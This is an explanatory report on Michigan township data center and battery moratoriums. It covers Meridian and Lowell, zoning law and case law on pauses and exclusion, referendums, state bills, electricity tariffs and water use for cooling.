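Ordinance 2026-04 has the same length, extension clause and waiver. It covers rechargeable battery facilities that take electricity from the grid or from nearby power plants, mainly to send it back to the grid. It therefore excludes home batteries and the backup batteries inside a data center. The data center ordinance covers those backup batteries, since it lists battery storage as a typical feature of a data center.

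Meridian's zoning ordinance had no rules for data centers or batteries, which came before the board as a single item in April. Trustee Peter Trezise told WKAR that the board included batteries because "we don't know what we don't know".

In the data center ordinance, the township expressed concern about water, energy and noise. For batteries, it put more weight on public safety, and the ordinance lists "hazard and explosion detection systems" among the typical equipment. Much of the rest of the battery ordinance repeats the data center text, sometimes awkwardly. For example, the township expressed concern about how much energy the batteries consume, although a grid battery returns most of the electricity it takes in.

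Fire is the more obvious danger. Williamstown Township, Meridian's neighbor to the east, addresses it in its draft rules, *Zoning Revisions Regarding Data Centers* (2026). Any data center with battery storage would have to meet the national fire safety standard for such systems, and the applicant would pay for any special training or equipment the local emergency service needed.

Batteries also take up much less land than a hyperscale campus, so Meridian's shortage of industrial sites is less likely to keep them out. The battery moratorium may therefore have been the more useful of the two, though it attracted less attention.

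### Hendrickson's reasons

Supervisor Scott Hendrickson told WKAR that a data center was unlikely ever to come to Meridian because the township has so little viable industrial land. Schmitt's figures from April support this. Only six of Meridian's 22 industrial parcels have no structure on them, and five of those six are unbuildable. The other is about four acres, next to an auto body shop.

Covenant Business Park in Lowell has 237 acres, while the Meridian lot has four, or about 174,000 square feet. A building that covered the entire Meridian lot would need three floors to reach the 500,000 square feet that Michigan Public's explainer associates with a hyperscale center.

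Hendrickson told Michigan Public that Meridian was not the best place for a data center, but that "in the off chance" someone disagreed, the township should have rules ready to protect residents. He told WKAR that he was particularly concerned about groundwater and power use.

He also said data centers should face at least as much scrutiny as projects that need a special use permit. This is a modest standard, since such projects can be as ordinary as a gas station or a bank with a drive-through, both of which the planning commission had scheduled for special use hearings in April.

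Hendrickson told Michigan Public that residents had generally opposed data centers and that there were "a lot of good reasons for that". But he described the moratorium as time to write "guardrails", and the ordinance does not direct anyone to exclude data centers.

### What a pause adds when nobody has applied

The moratorium added very little protection against a hyperscale campus. Meridian has vacant sites larger than the four-acre lot, including about 69 acres on Hannah Boulevard that the board rezoned for housing on May 7, the night it introduced the moratoriums. But that land had been zoned for offices and low-density homes, and a developer who wanted such a site for a data center would have needed a rezoning, which the board could refuse even without a moratorium.

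The main gap in the township's rules concerned smaller projects. A developer could have applied to build on the vacant industrial lot or bought one of the 16 industrial parcels with buildings on them. Because the zoning ordinance did not define data centers, the township would have had to decide whether the project fit an existing industrial use. If it did, and the use needed no special permit, the township would have had to approve any site plan that met its general rules, which included no noise or water standards written for data centers. Small projects of this kind do occur in Michigan, including one in Garfield Township in August.

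Meridian could perhaps have waited for an application before passing a moratorium, as Garfield did, but it might have had to move unusually fast, since its moratorium took eight weeks from discussion to publication. A late moratorium is also easier to attack as an attempt to stop one applicant. Garfield's supervisor, Joe McManus, said that municipalities with "knee-jerk moratoriums" were losing in court, according to Milligan. He was explaining why Garfield had first adopted a formal procedure for moratoriums, and the article does not identify the cases. Meridian had no applicant who could sue over a stalled project.

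The resolution that introduced the data center ordinance similarly says the pause would let the township write rules "without being concerned about pending applications".

The board could have written the rules without a moratorium, and that would probably have worked because so little land was available. The moratorium protected against the unlikely event of an application arriving before the rules were finished, and it had little downside. Its deadline might also have sped up the drafting, though less than if an applicant had been waiting for it to pass.

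### Other communities around Lansing

Events that autumn showed that a proposal could arrive without warning. In October 2026 the Lansing Economic Area Partnership, a regional development organization, said it was working with a company called Lighthouse Sustainability to explore a data center on 423 acres in Delhi Township, south of Lansing (Witke, 2026, *Data center development proposed for Delhi Charter Township*). Township officials said they had known nothing about it (CBS News, *Delhi Township officials say they knew nothing about Holt-area data center plan*). The process in Lowell had started confidentially, but the backers in Delhi defended going public early, saying they wanted residents "to know everything first".

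*Michigan township rejects data center pitch before talks even begin* (House, 2026) reported that within days, local officials had urged the developers to "cease all efforts". So a township can respond quickly even when a plan takes it by surprise. But urging a developer to stop doesn't force it to, while a moratorium at least halts the township's own approvals.

Another proposal, in Windsor Township in neighboring Eaton County, became public on November 16 (Saliby, 2026, *Data center proposed for Windsor Township in Eaton County*). Neither project makes Meridian a likely target. The Delhi site is about 100 times the size of Meridian's one buildable industrial lot.

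Lansing's experience is closer to what Meridian might face, because the project there was downtown. The AI company Deep Green withdrew its proposal in April after months of debate, and Councilmember Ryan Kost drafted a moratorium the same month. The council passed it 7-1 in July, according to Michigan Public's *Lansing passes 6-month data center moratorium*. It lasts 182 days, from July 27, 2026, to January 25, 2027.

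Lansing, like Meridian, had no live proposal, but speakers at its meeting made arguments that don't appear in Meridian's April and May minutes. Jason Brown of UA Local 333, a union, said a moratorium made the city look "unwilling to hear any new ideas" about growth. Brad Clark, a resident, accepted that the city needed time to write regulations but warned it against using the time to keep data centers out. Jeremy Garza, who cast the only no vote, asked why the council had singled out data centers when other companies also cause noise and water problems.

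Garza's objection applies to Meridian too. A general noise limit would protect residents from a loud factory as well as a loud data center. But some issues are more specific, and Williamstown's March 30 draft suggests what Meridian's attorneys might have had to write.

The Williamstown draft sorts data centers by type. Small ones that serve a single business and draw less than 150 kilowatts would need only site plan approval. Hyperscale centers, centers that rent space to several companies and centers in shipping containers could go only in one planned development district, the Green Zone, after a fuller review. For these larger projects the draft includes:

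- a setback of 300 feet from any residential property
- a sound limit of 45 decibels at the property line, averaged over the day with extra weight for evening and night, and yearly sound surveys once the center is running
- closed-loop or recycled water for cooling, unless the applicant shows that another system would not affect drinking water
- a study of the effect on private wells up to a mile away
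- written confirmation from the utility that it can serve the center without disrupting other customers, and a promise from the applicant to absorb any rate increases caused by grid upgrades

Williamstown had this draft a week before Meridian's board first discussed the subject. With a detailed model next door, six months looks reasonable for producing a first draft, though public hearings and revisions could take longer. East Lansing, which borders Meridian on the west, extended its own moratorium in August while planning stricter zoning, according to Roth (2026), in *East Lansing extends data center moratorium as it plans zoning changes*. Mayor Erik Altmann said the city hoped to avoid the backlash seen in nearby communities by proposing strict requirements from the start.

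### What happened when the six months ended

As of December 5, 2026, there is no known record of Meridian adopting permanent data center rules, extending the moratorium or announcing that it had lapsed. The same is true of the battery moratorium.

The data center and battery ordinances took effect on publication, so their six-month pauses are better counted from the June 3 notices than from the board's vote. That puts the end date at about December 3 instead of November 19. On the ordinary reading of the text, both pauses have expired unless the board extended them.

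The board may have extended the moratorium without attracting notice. An extension needs only a resolution, and Meridian publishes each meeting's minutes in the packet for a later meeting, so a vote in late November or early December could take weeks to appear in the public record. If the board did not extend the moratorium, the township is back where it was in April, with a zoning ordinance that does not define data centers and one buildable industrial lot where that omission might matter.

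## What does Michigan law let a township do?

A Michigan township can pause data center applications for a limited time, decide where data centers may go, and set standards for them. The state's zoning act usually prevents it from excluding them altogether. The limits on moratoriums come mostly from court decisions, which conflict on how a board must adopt one.

### Where the power to pause comes from

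No Michigan statute authorizes a local government to adopt a moratorium, according to the Michigan State University Extension article *A zoning moratorium should only be done with caution*. The nearest provision, section 404 of the Michigan Zoning Enabling Act, lets a township adopt interim zoning for one year, renewable for up to two more, while it prepares its first zoning ordinance. Lowell and Meridian already have zoning ordinances, so section 404 doesn't apply to them.

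Townships with existing zoning rely on broader powers, and MSU Extension's *Caution* identifies two. Section 201 of the act lets local governments regulate land development to promote public health, safety and welfare. The police power is a general authority to pass laws for the same purposes. Because neither explicitly covers a pause, *Caution* recommends that a township write a moratorium procedure into its zoning ordinance before it needs one.

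Michigan appeals courts accepted some short pauses in the 1970s, including one on building permits in part of Grand Rapids and one on sewer connections in Harrison Township. In 2002 the US Supreme Court ruled that even a 32-month moratorium around Lake Tahoe was not automatically a "taking", a seizure of property for which the government owes compensation. That ruling concerned the federal Constitution, so it doesn't settle whether a Michigan township has adopted a moratorium properly under state law.

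### Why six to twelve months

A court reviewing a moratorium asks whether it is reasonable. The township has to act in good faith and for a public purpose, and keep the pause fairly short. The law firm Dalton and Tomich, writing about interim zoning, cites the Michigan Supreme Court's 2010 *Kyser* decision, under which courts presume that a zoning ordinance is valid unless the challenger proves that it advances no reasonable governmental interest. That is hard to prove against a township that has no data center rules and is actively writing some.

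Christopher Patterson, an attorney who advises municipalities on data center moratoriums, told Michigan Public that a moratorium's length should depend on how much time and research the new rules require. A township has to consult its master plan, study water, electricity and noise, choose the districts where each type of data center fits, and then draft standards. Six months to a year may be tight, but Patterson said moratoriums of that length are generally defensible under case law.

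In 2005, a federal appeals court accepted a 182-day moratorium in Van Buren Township, long before the data center dispute there. Lansing's current data center moratorium is the same length. MSU Extension expects courts to be skeptical of a moratorium longer than a year. It suggests six months at most, with one extension of up to six months if the township can state new facts to justify it.

MSU Extension also advises townships to explain how a moratorium addresses a direct and immediate threat to the public, and to give a specific end date. Meridian's ordinance is weak on both points because no developer had shown interest and the end date is ambiguous. That matters little as long as there is no applicant who could sue the township.

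### Ordinance or resolution?

A resolution takes fewer steps than an ordinance, so it is tempting for a board in a hurry.

Ellington Township, in Michigan's Thumb region, used a resolution in November 2016. A newly elected majority imposed a 12-month moratorium on wind energy projects while a developer's application was pending. Ludington (2018), in *Tuscola Wind III, LLC v. Ellington Township et al*, ruled for the federal district court that the moratorium was void, for two separate reasons:

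- Refusing to process applications that the zoning ordinance allows changes the zoning, even if only for a time, so the township had to follow the zoning act's procedure for amendments.
- A township can't suspend an ordinance with anything less than another ordinance, a principle that lawyers call legislative equivalency.

State courts have not been consistent about this.

| Township and year of ruling | Moratorium | Outcome |
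|---|---|---|
| Orion, 2009 | Up to 300 days by resolution, with a waiver procedure | Court of Appeals upheld it |
| Ellington, 2018 | 12 months by resolution, renewable, with no waiver | Federal district court voided it |
| Metamora, 2021 | By resolution, on gravel mining | Court of Appeals rejected the challenge |
| Speaker, 2025 | On wind projects, without a zoning amendment | Trial court ruled against the township; Court of Appeals dismissed the appeal as moot |

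The Orion court treated the moratorium before it as a short deferral that didn't need an ordinance. Ludington declined to follow that ruling, partly because it was unpublished and therefore not binding, and partly because it had not directly addressed legislative equivalency. The State Bar of Michigan's *e-Journal Summary* (2021) reports that the mining company in the Metamora case failed to support its argument that the township couldn't use a resolution. That is narrower than a ruling that resolutions are always enough. The Speaker appeal could have clarified the law, but the State Bar of Michigan's *e-Journal Summary* (2025) reports that the township had already heard and denied the developer's application, leaving the court nothing to decide.

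An ordinance is therefore the safer choice, and both Lowell and Meridian used one, but it may not be enough by itself. If a moratorium is a zoning change, as Ludington held, the township also has to follow the act's other steps for an amendment, including a planning commission hearing. Meridian's moratorium could also have a timing problem, because it was to take effect immediately, while a zoning amendment generally takes effect seven days after publication, according to MSU Extension's *Zoning petitions*.

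Meridian's power to extend the pause by resolution raises the Ellington question again, although the township could argue that its ordinance authorizes the extension. Meridian's waiver procedure resembles the one that helped Orion Township in court. Marengo Township has a nearly identical clause.

### When a developer has already applied

In December 2025, residents of Van Buren Township asked whether the township could use a moratorium to stop a data center project that turned out to be Google's. The township answered, "Not without significant potential for liability," in its *Project Cannoli Data Center Question Responses from the December 16, 2025 Meeting*. The developer had already submitted a site plan, and the township said the rules in force on the submission date applied to it. The township added that most of the communities that had adopted moratoriums were dealing with rezoning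 requests.

The Metamora case shows why that difference matters. The gravel company had applied for a conditional rezoning and a special use before the township imposed a moratorium and later amended its zoning ordinance. The Court of Appeals found that the company had not shown a constitutional right to have its application considered within a certain time. It also let the township apply the amended ordinance, because the company had not shown that the township amended it to gain an advantage in the lawsuit.

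Lowell's position in May 2026 was closer to Metamora's than to Van Buren's. Franklin Partners had a suspended rezoning request on file, and Microsoft did not yet have a site plan under review. A six-month moratorium adopted in good faith would probably have been defensible, even if it applied to that request. Legal risk was a reason for the board to word the ordinance carefully, but not a strong reason to reject it.

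A project doesn't necessarily go ahead when a township loses such a case. Ludington ordered Ellington Township to consider the wind application under its existing ordinance, but didn't set a deadline or order the township to approve the project. In Speaker, the trial court set a date for considering the application, and the township then turned the project down.

### Why a township can't refuse every data center

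Section 207 of Michigan's 2006 zoning act forbids zoning ordinances and individual zoning decisions from having "the effect of totally prohibiting the establishment of a land use" in a township when there is a demonstrated need for that use, either in the township or in "the surrounding area within the state". The rule does not apply if the township has no appropriate location for the use or if the use is unlawful.

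A township can therefore turn down a particular site if data centers could realistically be built elsewhere within its borders. It can also set strict standards, though the University of Michigan guide warns that they must be reasonable and should be based on facts. Large setbacks on small industrial lots could exclude data centers in practice even if the ordinance lists them as an allowed use.

The meaning of "demonstrated need" is less clear. A solar developer raised the issue in Benton Township, near Lansing, and the trial judge found no demonstrated need for solar power in or around the township. In *Sandstone Creek Solar, LLC v. Township of Benton* (Gadola, 2021), the Michigan Court of Appeals sent that claim back because the judge had dismissed it without giving the developer proper notice. The court didn't settle what counts as need.

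A data center developer could cite the demand for computing and Michigan's tax exemptions for the industry as evidence of need. A township could reply that the law concerns need in the surrounding area, and that a hyperscale center's customers are spread over several states. That argument seems reasonable, but a township would have to risk a lawsuit to find out whether a court agreed.

### Saline Township: from refusal to construction

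Saline Township, south of Ann Arbor, has 2,277 people. In 2025 the developer Related Digital asked it to rezone 575 acres of farmland for the campus that Oracle and OpenAI plan to use. The board refused on September 10, voting 4 to 1. Treasurer Jennifer Zink said at the time that the project conflicted with the master plan and that the fire department and emergency services were not ready for it. Related Digital sued two days later, according to Planet Detroit (2025).

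The landowners joined the suit, which made three claims. The main one was exclusionary zoning, on the grounds that the township had no data centers, no land zoned for industry or research, and no land marked for those uses in its master plan. The other two were that the refusal violated state law and the township's own zoning standards, and that it was arbitrary and therefore violated due process. The Sun Times News published excerpts from the complaint. To counter the exception for a township with no suitable location, the complaint described the property as an ideal site for a data center, while alleging that the township had few others, if any.

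On September 24, David Landry, an attorney who would have defended the township at trial, told residents that the plaintiffs had evidence for their claim. Landry thought a court could reasonably treat all of Washtenaw County as the surrounding area when deciding whether there was a demonstrated need. A need within the county would have been much easier for the developer to show than a need among Saline's own residents.

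On October 1, three weeks after its refusal, the board voted to settle. WEMU's *Saline Township approves consent agreement for rejected data center* (2025) reports that the township's other attorney, Fred Lucas, said the vote was not a sign of support for the project. Lucas told Planet Detroit that the township saw the settlement as "the lesser of two evils".

The settlement took the form of a consent judgment, an agreement that a court enters as its own order. It zoned the site for industry and let the data center go ahead on these terms:

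- $8 million for area fire services, $4 million for farmland preservation and $2 million for community projects
- no water for cooling, and repairs to neighbors' wells at the developer's expense if its operations dry them up
- a noise limit of 55 decibels
- about 200 acres of preserved farmland, open space and wetlands
- no later expansion, and a fund for dismantling the facility

Tim Bruneau, a resident, thought the township should have demanded far more or refused to settle. He said the township's lawyers had frightened the board by mentioning a $50 million judgment against a northern Michigan community in another zoning dispute. Lucas had called such an outcome "rare, but it's not impossible". He defended the settlement by saying that if the township had lost in court, it would have had the data center without the protections. The settlement also created an industrial site, which could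 help Saline resist the next exclusion claim.

Opponents then challenged the settlement, arguing in part that a township can't use a consent judgment to rezone land, according to another report by Planet Detroit (2025). Lucas replied that case law allows it. In February 2026 a judge refused to let a neighbor join the case, ruling that the request came months too late, Planet Detroit reported. By late April the companies were describing major construction as "well underway", according to Michigan Public's *Saline Township data center* (2026), and they held a groundbreaking in June.

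No court decided whether Saline's zoning was exclusionary, so the case is a poor guide to how a judge would rule elsewhere. Lucas said other communities may have more room to resist, because Saline's problem came largely from having no industrial land. The case is better evidence of the pressure a lawsuit puts on a small township. When Bridge Michigan asked, Supervisor Tom Hammond agreed that residents sometimes think local officials have more power to stop data centers than they do.

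### Van Buren Township: when the zoning already allows it

Unlike Saline's board, Van Buren Township's had no rezoning to refuse, because the township's light industrial district already permitted "High Tech, Data Processing, and Computer Centers". The definition covered telemarketing businesses and phone message centers as well as data centers, and it made no distinction by size. The township concluded that Google's 282-acre campus fit the definition.

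In early 2026 the developer, Panattoni, brought its preliminary site plan to the planning commission. About 1,400 people had signed a petition raising concerns about the project, and the meeting lasted nearly five hours. Trey Brice, Panattoni's attorney, called the data center a "by right" use that the commission had to approve if the plan met the rules. Laura Kurkowski replied during public comment that nobody had imagined a project this large when the township wrote those rules, and that scale, intensity and community impact matter.

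The commission approved the plan 5-2, Planet Detroit reported. Jackson Pahle, who voted no, cited a provision in the township's ordinance about orderly development without undue burden on residents. Commissioner Jeff Jahr said the plan complied with the ordinance and the commission had a duty to move it forward.

The commission did make preliminary approval conditional on a development agreement with the township board. When it approved the final plan in October, several members praised Google's willingness to limit noise, according to House. The township could negotiate how Google built the campus, but by then it had very little power to prevent construction.

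### What Lowell could still decide

If Lowell's board approved both of Microsoft's requests, the township would be in much the same position as Van Buren. At site plan review, general objections to the project's size or to data centers would carry little weight.

The conditional rezoning would give Lowell one advantage by binding Microsoft to its commitments. The board would need to settle any missing details, such as a water limit, before approving the rezoning, while it could still say no.

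If Lowell Township adopted its data center ordinance before Microsoft submitted a site plan, reviewers could apply the new limits on noise, water and setbacks. If the site plan came first, Microsoft could argue that the earlier rules applied, as Van Buren's officials accepted in their own case. The Metamora ruling gives townships some basis for disagreeing, but Lowell can avoid the dispute by adopting its ordinance first.

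The board could also make data centers a special use instead of a permitted one, so that reviewers could attach conditions to Microsoft's project and later ones. The conditions would have to be reasonable. According to the University of Michigan guide, a township has limited power to require unrelated benefits, such as money for parks, in exchange for zoning approval, or to enforce a developer's promise to provide them.

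Such promises are easier to enforce when the developer receives a public subsidy in return. Microsoft has offered to forgo property tax abatements, so Lowell can't bargain with those. The state grant for water and sewer lines at the business park might serve the same purpose, but the township's attorney would need to check whether the grant's terms allow that.

The township can also legally refuse both requests, but with some risk. Lowell has industrial land, which Saline lacked, but Microsoft or Franklin Partners could still claim that the township had excluded data centers if no district allowed them. An ordinance that gives data centers a workable location somewhere in the township would be a good defense, even if the board turned down Covenant Business Park.

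### How voters can challenge a zoning change

Township voters can petition for a referendum on a zoning ordinance or an amendment to it, including a rezoning. Residents of Augusta Township, southeast of Ann Arbor, used this right to challenge a data center rezoning. Section 402 of the act, in the version published by the Michigan Legislature, sets short deadlines:

1. Within 7 days after the township publishes notice of the change, a registered voter files a notice of intent with the clerk. This stops the change from taking effect.
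2. Within 30 days after publication, petitioners file their signatures. They need at least 15% of the total vote for governor in the township at the last election for that office.
3. If the clerk finds the petition adequate, the change stays on hold until voters decide. It takes effect only if a majority approves it, at the next regular election or a special one.

Both deadlines run from publication, so a group that waits a week after filing its notice has only about three weeks left to collect signatures.

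Michigan's November 2026 vote for governor now sets the petition threshold. If all of Lowell Township's roughly 5,600 registered voters had voted for governor, a petition would need about 840 signatures, so the real number is probably lower. Residents of the City of Lowell could not sign, because the city is outside the township's zoning jurisdiction.

Microsoft needs both the text amendment and the rezoning, so a successful referendum on either could block its current plan. The referendum would not prevent a lawsuit, however. Section 207 limits the effect a township's zoning can have, and a developer could argue that the limit applies whether the board or the voters made the final decision.

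Voters cannot petition against every approval. Van Buren residents could not petition against Google's site plan because the township was applying its existing ordinance, not changing it. Interim zoning under section 404 is also exempt from petitions, as Gadola held in the Benton case. It is less clear whether voters can challenge a rezoning that comes through a consent judgment, as Saline's did. Justice Weaver of the Michigan Supreme Court (2005) wanted the court to consider that question in an earlier case and called it significant to the people of the state.

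### The state bills

Bills for a statewide moratorium would have taken the decision away from the Lowell board. Republican senators Jim Runestad and Ruth Johnson introduced Michigan Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1018* (2026) on June 4, less than three weeks after Lowell's vote. It would bar local governments from approving site plans, permits or any "other authorization" for a data center until April 1, 2027. The state environmental department could not issue permits either, and nobody could start operating a data center. An operator that ignored the ban would face a fine of up to $1,000 a day, a trivial amount for a hyperscale company. The attorney general or a county prosecutor could also ask a court to stop the operator.

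One companion bill, Senate Bill 1019, would make local zoning subject to the moratorium, and another, Senate Bill 1020, would stop the Michigan Public Service Commission from approving power contracts or special rates for qualifying data centers, according to Watershed Voice (2026). A bipartisan group in the House supported a similar package, which would also pause new projects until April 2027, Michigan Public (2026) reported.

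Sen. Jim Runestad described the Senate plan as a one-year moratorium in *Runestad introduces legislation to create a 365-day moratorium*. But the bill has a fixed end date, so the moratorium has become shorter each month the bill has waited. By December 5, fewer than four months remained. Michigan laws normally take effect 90 days after the legislative session ends unless two-thirds of each chamber votes to speed them up. Without that vote, a bill passed in December would take effect at about the time its moratorium expired.

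Other bills would set permanent standards. In December 2025, Democratic senators proposed limiting water withdrawals above 2 million gallons a day, according to Michigan Public (2025). A broader package followed in June 2026. Michigan Public's *New data center regulations proposed in the Michigan Senate* (2026) reported that the package would cap water use, make developers pay up front for at least 20 years of power costs, and limit officials' ability to sign nondisclosure agreements.

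The June package would also require companies to sign community benefit agreements, according to Michigan Senate Democrats' *Legislation would shield Michigan workers, consumers, and natural resources*. This would help townships, which have little power to demand such benefits through zoning. Governor Gretchen Whitmer proposed similar laws and a pledge for companies to sign in July, according to Jackson's *Whitmer data center proposal echoes legislative Dem plans* (2026).

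None of these bills is known to have passed either chamber by December 5, 2026. Begay and Jackson (2026) reported in *Michigan House closes out key bill-passing window* that the House's chance to advance its own bills had effectively ended that week. The Senate was preparing for a final push, but the House would still have to approve any Senate bill before the two-year session ended. In 2027, lawmakers would have to reintroduce any bill that had not passed.

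## Would a data center raise bills, strain water or pay its way?

Microsoft's campus would probably put little strain on Lowell's water supply if the company builds the cooling system it described in March. The campus could also bring in millions of dollars in property tax. Its effect on electric bills is harder to predict. State regulators have limited the damage if a data center closes early, but they haven't settled how to divide the cost of new power supplies between data centers and other customers.

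### Does 100 megawatts equal 70,000 homes?

The petition *No Lowell Data Center* compares a campus of 100 megawatts or more to over 70,000 homes. Running constantly, a 100-megawatt campus would use 876 million kilowatt-hours a year. Divided among 70,000 homes, that is about 12,500 kilowatt-hours each, or roughly 1,040 a month, which residents can compare with their own bills. If the average home used 10,000 kilowatt-hours a year, the same campus would match almost 88,000 homes.

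Other published comparisons are similar. Bridge Michigan equates the 1,400 megawatts planned for Saline Township with more than a million homes, or at least 71,000 per 100 megawatts. In Michigan Public's *Behind the data center pushback in Michigan*, a resident of Pavilion Township, near Kalamazoo, used a ratio that works out to 75,000 homes per 100 megawatts. A data center may not always run at full power, but at 80% of capacity, a 100-megawatt center would use as much electricity as about 70,000 homes that each use 10,000 kilowatt-hours a year.

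The petition's arithmetic is therefore reasonable, but its 100-megawatt figure is weaker because Microsoft has not published one for Lowell. Whether heavy electricity use raises other customers' bills depends on what the utility has to build or buy, and who pays for it.

### The state's terms for very large customers

A utility has to invest in power supplies, lines and substations before a large data center opens. If the data center closes, or never grows to the planned size, the utility's other customers could pay for equipment that nobody needs. Regulators call these stranded costs.

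In November 2025 the Michigan Public Service Commission approved Consumers Energy's large-load tariff, which sets terms for very large customers. The order includes a 100-megawatt threshold, a 15-year term and an 80% minimum (Michigan Public Service Commission, 2025). The largest customer then on the same general rate used 28 megawatts, according to the commission's *MPSC approves terms of service between Consumers Energy and data centers* (2025).

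| Subject | Terms in the order |
|---|---|
| Who is covered | Customers of 100 megawatts or more, including those that reach 100 by combining sites of at least 20 megawatts |
| Ramp-up | Up to 5 years to reach full power |
| Contract length | 15 years after the ramp-up, then automatic 5-year extensions |
| Notice to end the contract | 4 years |
| Minimum bill | Demand charges on at least 80% of contracted capacity, starting after the ramp-up |
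| Exit fee | The minimum monthly bill times the months left in the contract |
| Collateral | Half the exit fee, unless the commission approves another amount |
| Study costs | $100,000 in advance, later adjusted to the actual cost |

The 80% minimum was a compromise. The Data Center Coalition, an industry group, wanted 70%, while a group of environmental and consumer organizations wanted 90%.

These terms might not apply in Lowell, because a 90-megawatt campus would be too small unless Microsoft combined it with other sites, such as any it builds in Gaines or Dorr townships.

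### If a 500-megawatt site stands idle

Demand charges depend on how much power a customer can draw at once and are separate from charges for the electricity it uses. After the ramp-up, a company with a 500-megawatt contract would pay demand charges on at least 400 megawatts, even if it switched off every server.

Suppose those charges came to $15 per kilowatt each month, a round number for illustration, not Consumers' actual rate. If the site used no electricity, the company would still owe $6 million a month, or $72 million a year. Over the 15-year term, that would total $1.08 billion.

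If the company left with ten years remaining, the exit fee would be $720 million. Consumers Energy would have to try to reduce that fee, for example by selling the unused capacity or giving it to other customers. The collateral would be $360 million.

Some costs could still reach other customers:

- **The unbilled 20%.** Consumers would have prepared for 500 megawatts but would collect demand charges on only 400. At the same assumed rate, the difference is $18 million a year.
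- **A bankruptcy.** If the company couldn't pay the exit fee, the collateral would cover only half of it. The commission said it would decide who pays any remaining stranded costs if that happened.
- **Equipment that outlasts the contract.** A Consumers witness testified that the utility may pay off a new power plant over 30 years, twice the length of the contract.

These are much smaller risks than having no minimum bill or exit fee at all. They also depend on something going wrong.

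### If the data center runs as planned

A busy data center could raise bills too. Utilities divide many of their costs among customer groups by formula. If Consumers Energy has to buy expensive new power for a data center and the formula spreads the cost widely, households pay part of it.

During the tariff case, the environmental and consumer groups calculated that a 500-megawatt power purchase for a large customer would raise residential rates by 9.1% under the existing cost rules. Consumers did not rebut the figure. The commissioners called that result "unacceptable" in their order but left the division of costs to a later rate case, for which Consumers must submit six alternative methods.

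In the meantime, Consumers has to make a separate filing before each large customer starts service, showing that other customers won't pay the costs the large customer causes. The commission will try to decide each case within 90 days.

Consumers Energy (2025) argues that existing customers will benefit because a data center will pay its full cost plus part of the fixed costs that they now pay alone. The commission's chair, Dan Scripps, told Bridge Michigan that adding data centers could hold rates down if regulators and utilities did it right. A large customer spreads the cost of existing lines over more electricity sales, but it can also require new lines and power plants. Consumers expected transmission costs of up to $780 million if its forecast of 2,650 megawatts of new demand came true.

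Whether households gain or lose therefore depends on the rate case and on the filing for Microsoft's project. Neither the company's promise to pay a "fair share" nor the 9.1% calculation is a forecast for Lowell.

### The attorney general's challenges to DTE

The Consumers tariff doesn't cover DTE, which negotiates a separate contract with each data center. Attorney General Dana Nessel, who represents customers in utility cases, is challenging the commission's approval of DTE's contracts for the Saline and Van Buren campuses.

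The Saline dispute is mainly about procedure. The commission approved those contracts *ex parte*, without a contested case in which other parties could examine the evidence and question witnesses. State law allows this if the utility shows that its plan won't raise customers' costs. In February, Michigan Public reported Nessel's complaint that DTE had not accepted the commission's conditions as ordered. The commission called the conditions "the strongest in the country".

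On March 27 the three commissioners unanimously refused to reopen or rehear the case, according to Michigan Department of Attorney General's *Attorney General’s Efforts to Review DTE Data Center Contracts Rejected Again* (2026). Nessel took it to the Michigan Court of Appeals. Her arguments appear in Michigan Department of Attorney General's *AG Nessel Briefs Appeal Over MPSC Approval of DTE’s Saline Data Center* (2026):

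- DTE's own filings acknowledged an increase in the cost of serving some customers, so the commission should not have used the *ex parte* process.
- DTE left out the cost of transmission investments needed to serve the site.
- DTE changed conditions meant to keep residential customers from paying for the data center, and the commission accepted the changes.

Planet Detroit (2026) reported that environmental groups also appealed and that the court combined the cases. DTE said it was confident in its contracts and described their customer protections as some of the best in the country.

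The Google contracts led to a similar dispute. Before the commission approved them, Nessel warned that other customers could end up paying infrastructure costs (Allnutt, 2026, *DTE wants approval for Google data center power contracts*). On October 30, she asked the commission to add stronger protections or reject the deal (Law360, *Mich. AG Challenges Google Data Center Power Deal Approval*). As of December 5, 2026, no ruling on either challenge was known.

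Nessel has not shown that either deal will raise household bills. Her best point is that outsiders can't check DTE's assurances while important parts of the Saline contracts remain secret. The Consumers case supports her. Consumers also asked for *ex parte* approval of its tariff, but the commission held a contested case, which produced the 9.1% figure.

That history matters for Lowell because Consumers' filing for each large customer will also start as an *ex parte* case. The commission can make it a contested case but doesn't have to.

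Before it approves the rezoning, Lowell Township can ask for a megawatt figure and require written confirmation that the utility can serve the campus, but it can't set electric rates. Michigan's commission decides what a data center pays, under rules that state lawmakers can change. Congress may add little, because the bill the US House backed 417 to 3 in September would only require state regulators to consider whether large users should pay for the infrastructure built to serve them (Groom and McCaskill, 2026, *US House advances first bill addressing economic impact of data center boom*). Michigan's commission has already considered that question, and the bill would not require a particular answer.

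### Saving water takes more electricity

Evaporative cooling uses a lot of water because the water carries the heat away as vapor. Evaporating a gallon removes about 2.5 kilowatt-hours of heat, so a data center that cooled 100 megawatts of equipment entirely this way would need nearly a million gallons a day. The project proposed in Augusta Township could use about that much, according to Planet Detroit (2026).

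The same arithmetic can test the developer's estimate of 30,000 gallons a day for Lowell. Evaporating that much water would remove the heat from only about 3 megawatts of equipment, so the estimate is plausible for a large campus only if the campus uses almost no evaporative cooling.

That fits the chillers and closed loop Microsoft appears to plan, but this kind of cooling uses more electricity. Bridge Michigan explains that a closed-loop system has to keep rechilling the same water. If a chiller removed four units of heat for each unit of electricity, cooling 100 megawatts of servers would take another 25 megawatts when the chillers did all the cooling. Michigan's cold months should lower the average extra demand, depending on the design.

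| Cooling method | Water used on site | Electricity for cooling |
|---|---|---|
| Outside air | Little or none | Low, mainly for fans |
| Evaporation | High in hot weather, otherwise little | Fairly low |
| Air-cooled chillers | Little or none | High |
| Closed loop at the chips | Little in the loop itself | Depends on how the system releases the heat outdoors |

A township rule that requires a "closed loop" without limiting total water use might not save much water. Microsoft says chip-level cooling can work with any of the other cooling methods, including evaporation, so water could circulate in a sealed loop around the chips while a separate system evaporated water outside.

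Annual averages can also hide the days when demand on a water plant is highest. Microsoft says a site in Wyoming uses water for cooling on only 37 days a year. A system like that needs water on hot days, when residents are also watering their lawns. A limit on daily water use would therefore protect Lowell better than a limit on the yearly total.

### Lowell's water plant

The City of Lowell's water plant can pump 1.5 million gallons a day. The city wants to double that and says its aquifer can provide 3.5 million. City manager Mike Burns told FOX 17 that a recent city study found no sign of a problem supplying the community.

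Some residents are less confident. Jim Turner told the township board in January that the area was "already behind the 8 ball on water", FOX 17 reported. Feedbagel's *Microsoft Identified as Company Behind Controversial Michigan Data Center Proposal*, a news summary, mentions past shortages in the township but gives no dates or cause. The cause matters because a larger plant could fix a shortage of pumping capacity but wouldn't help private wells that had run low.

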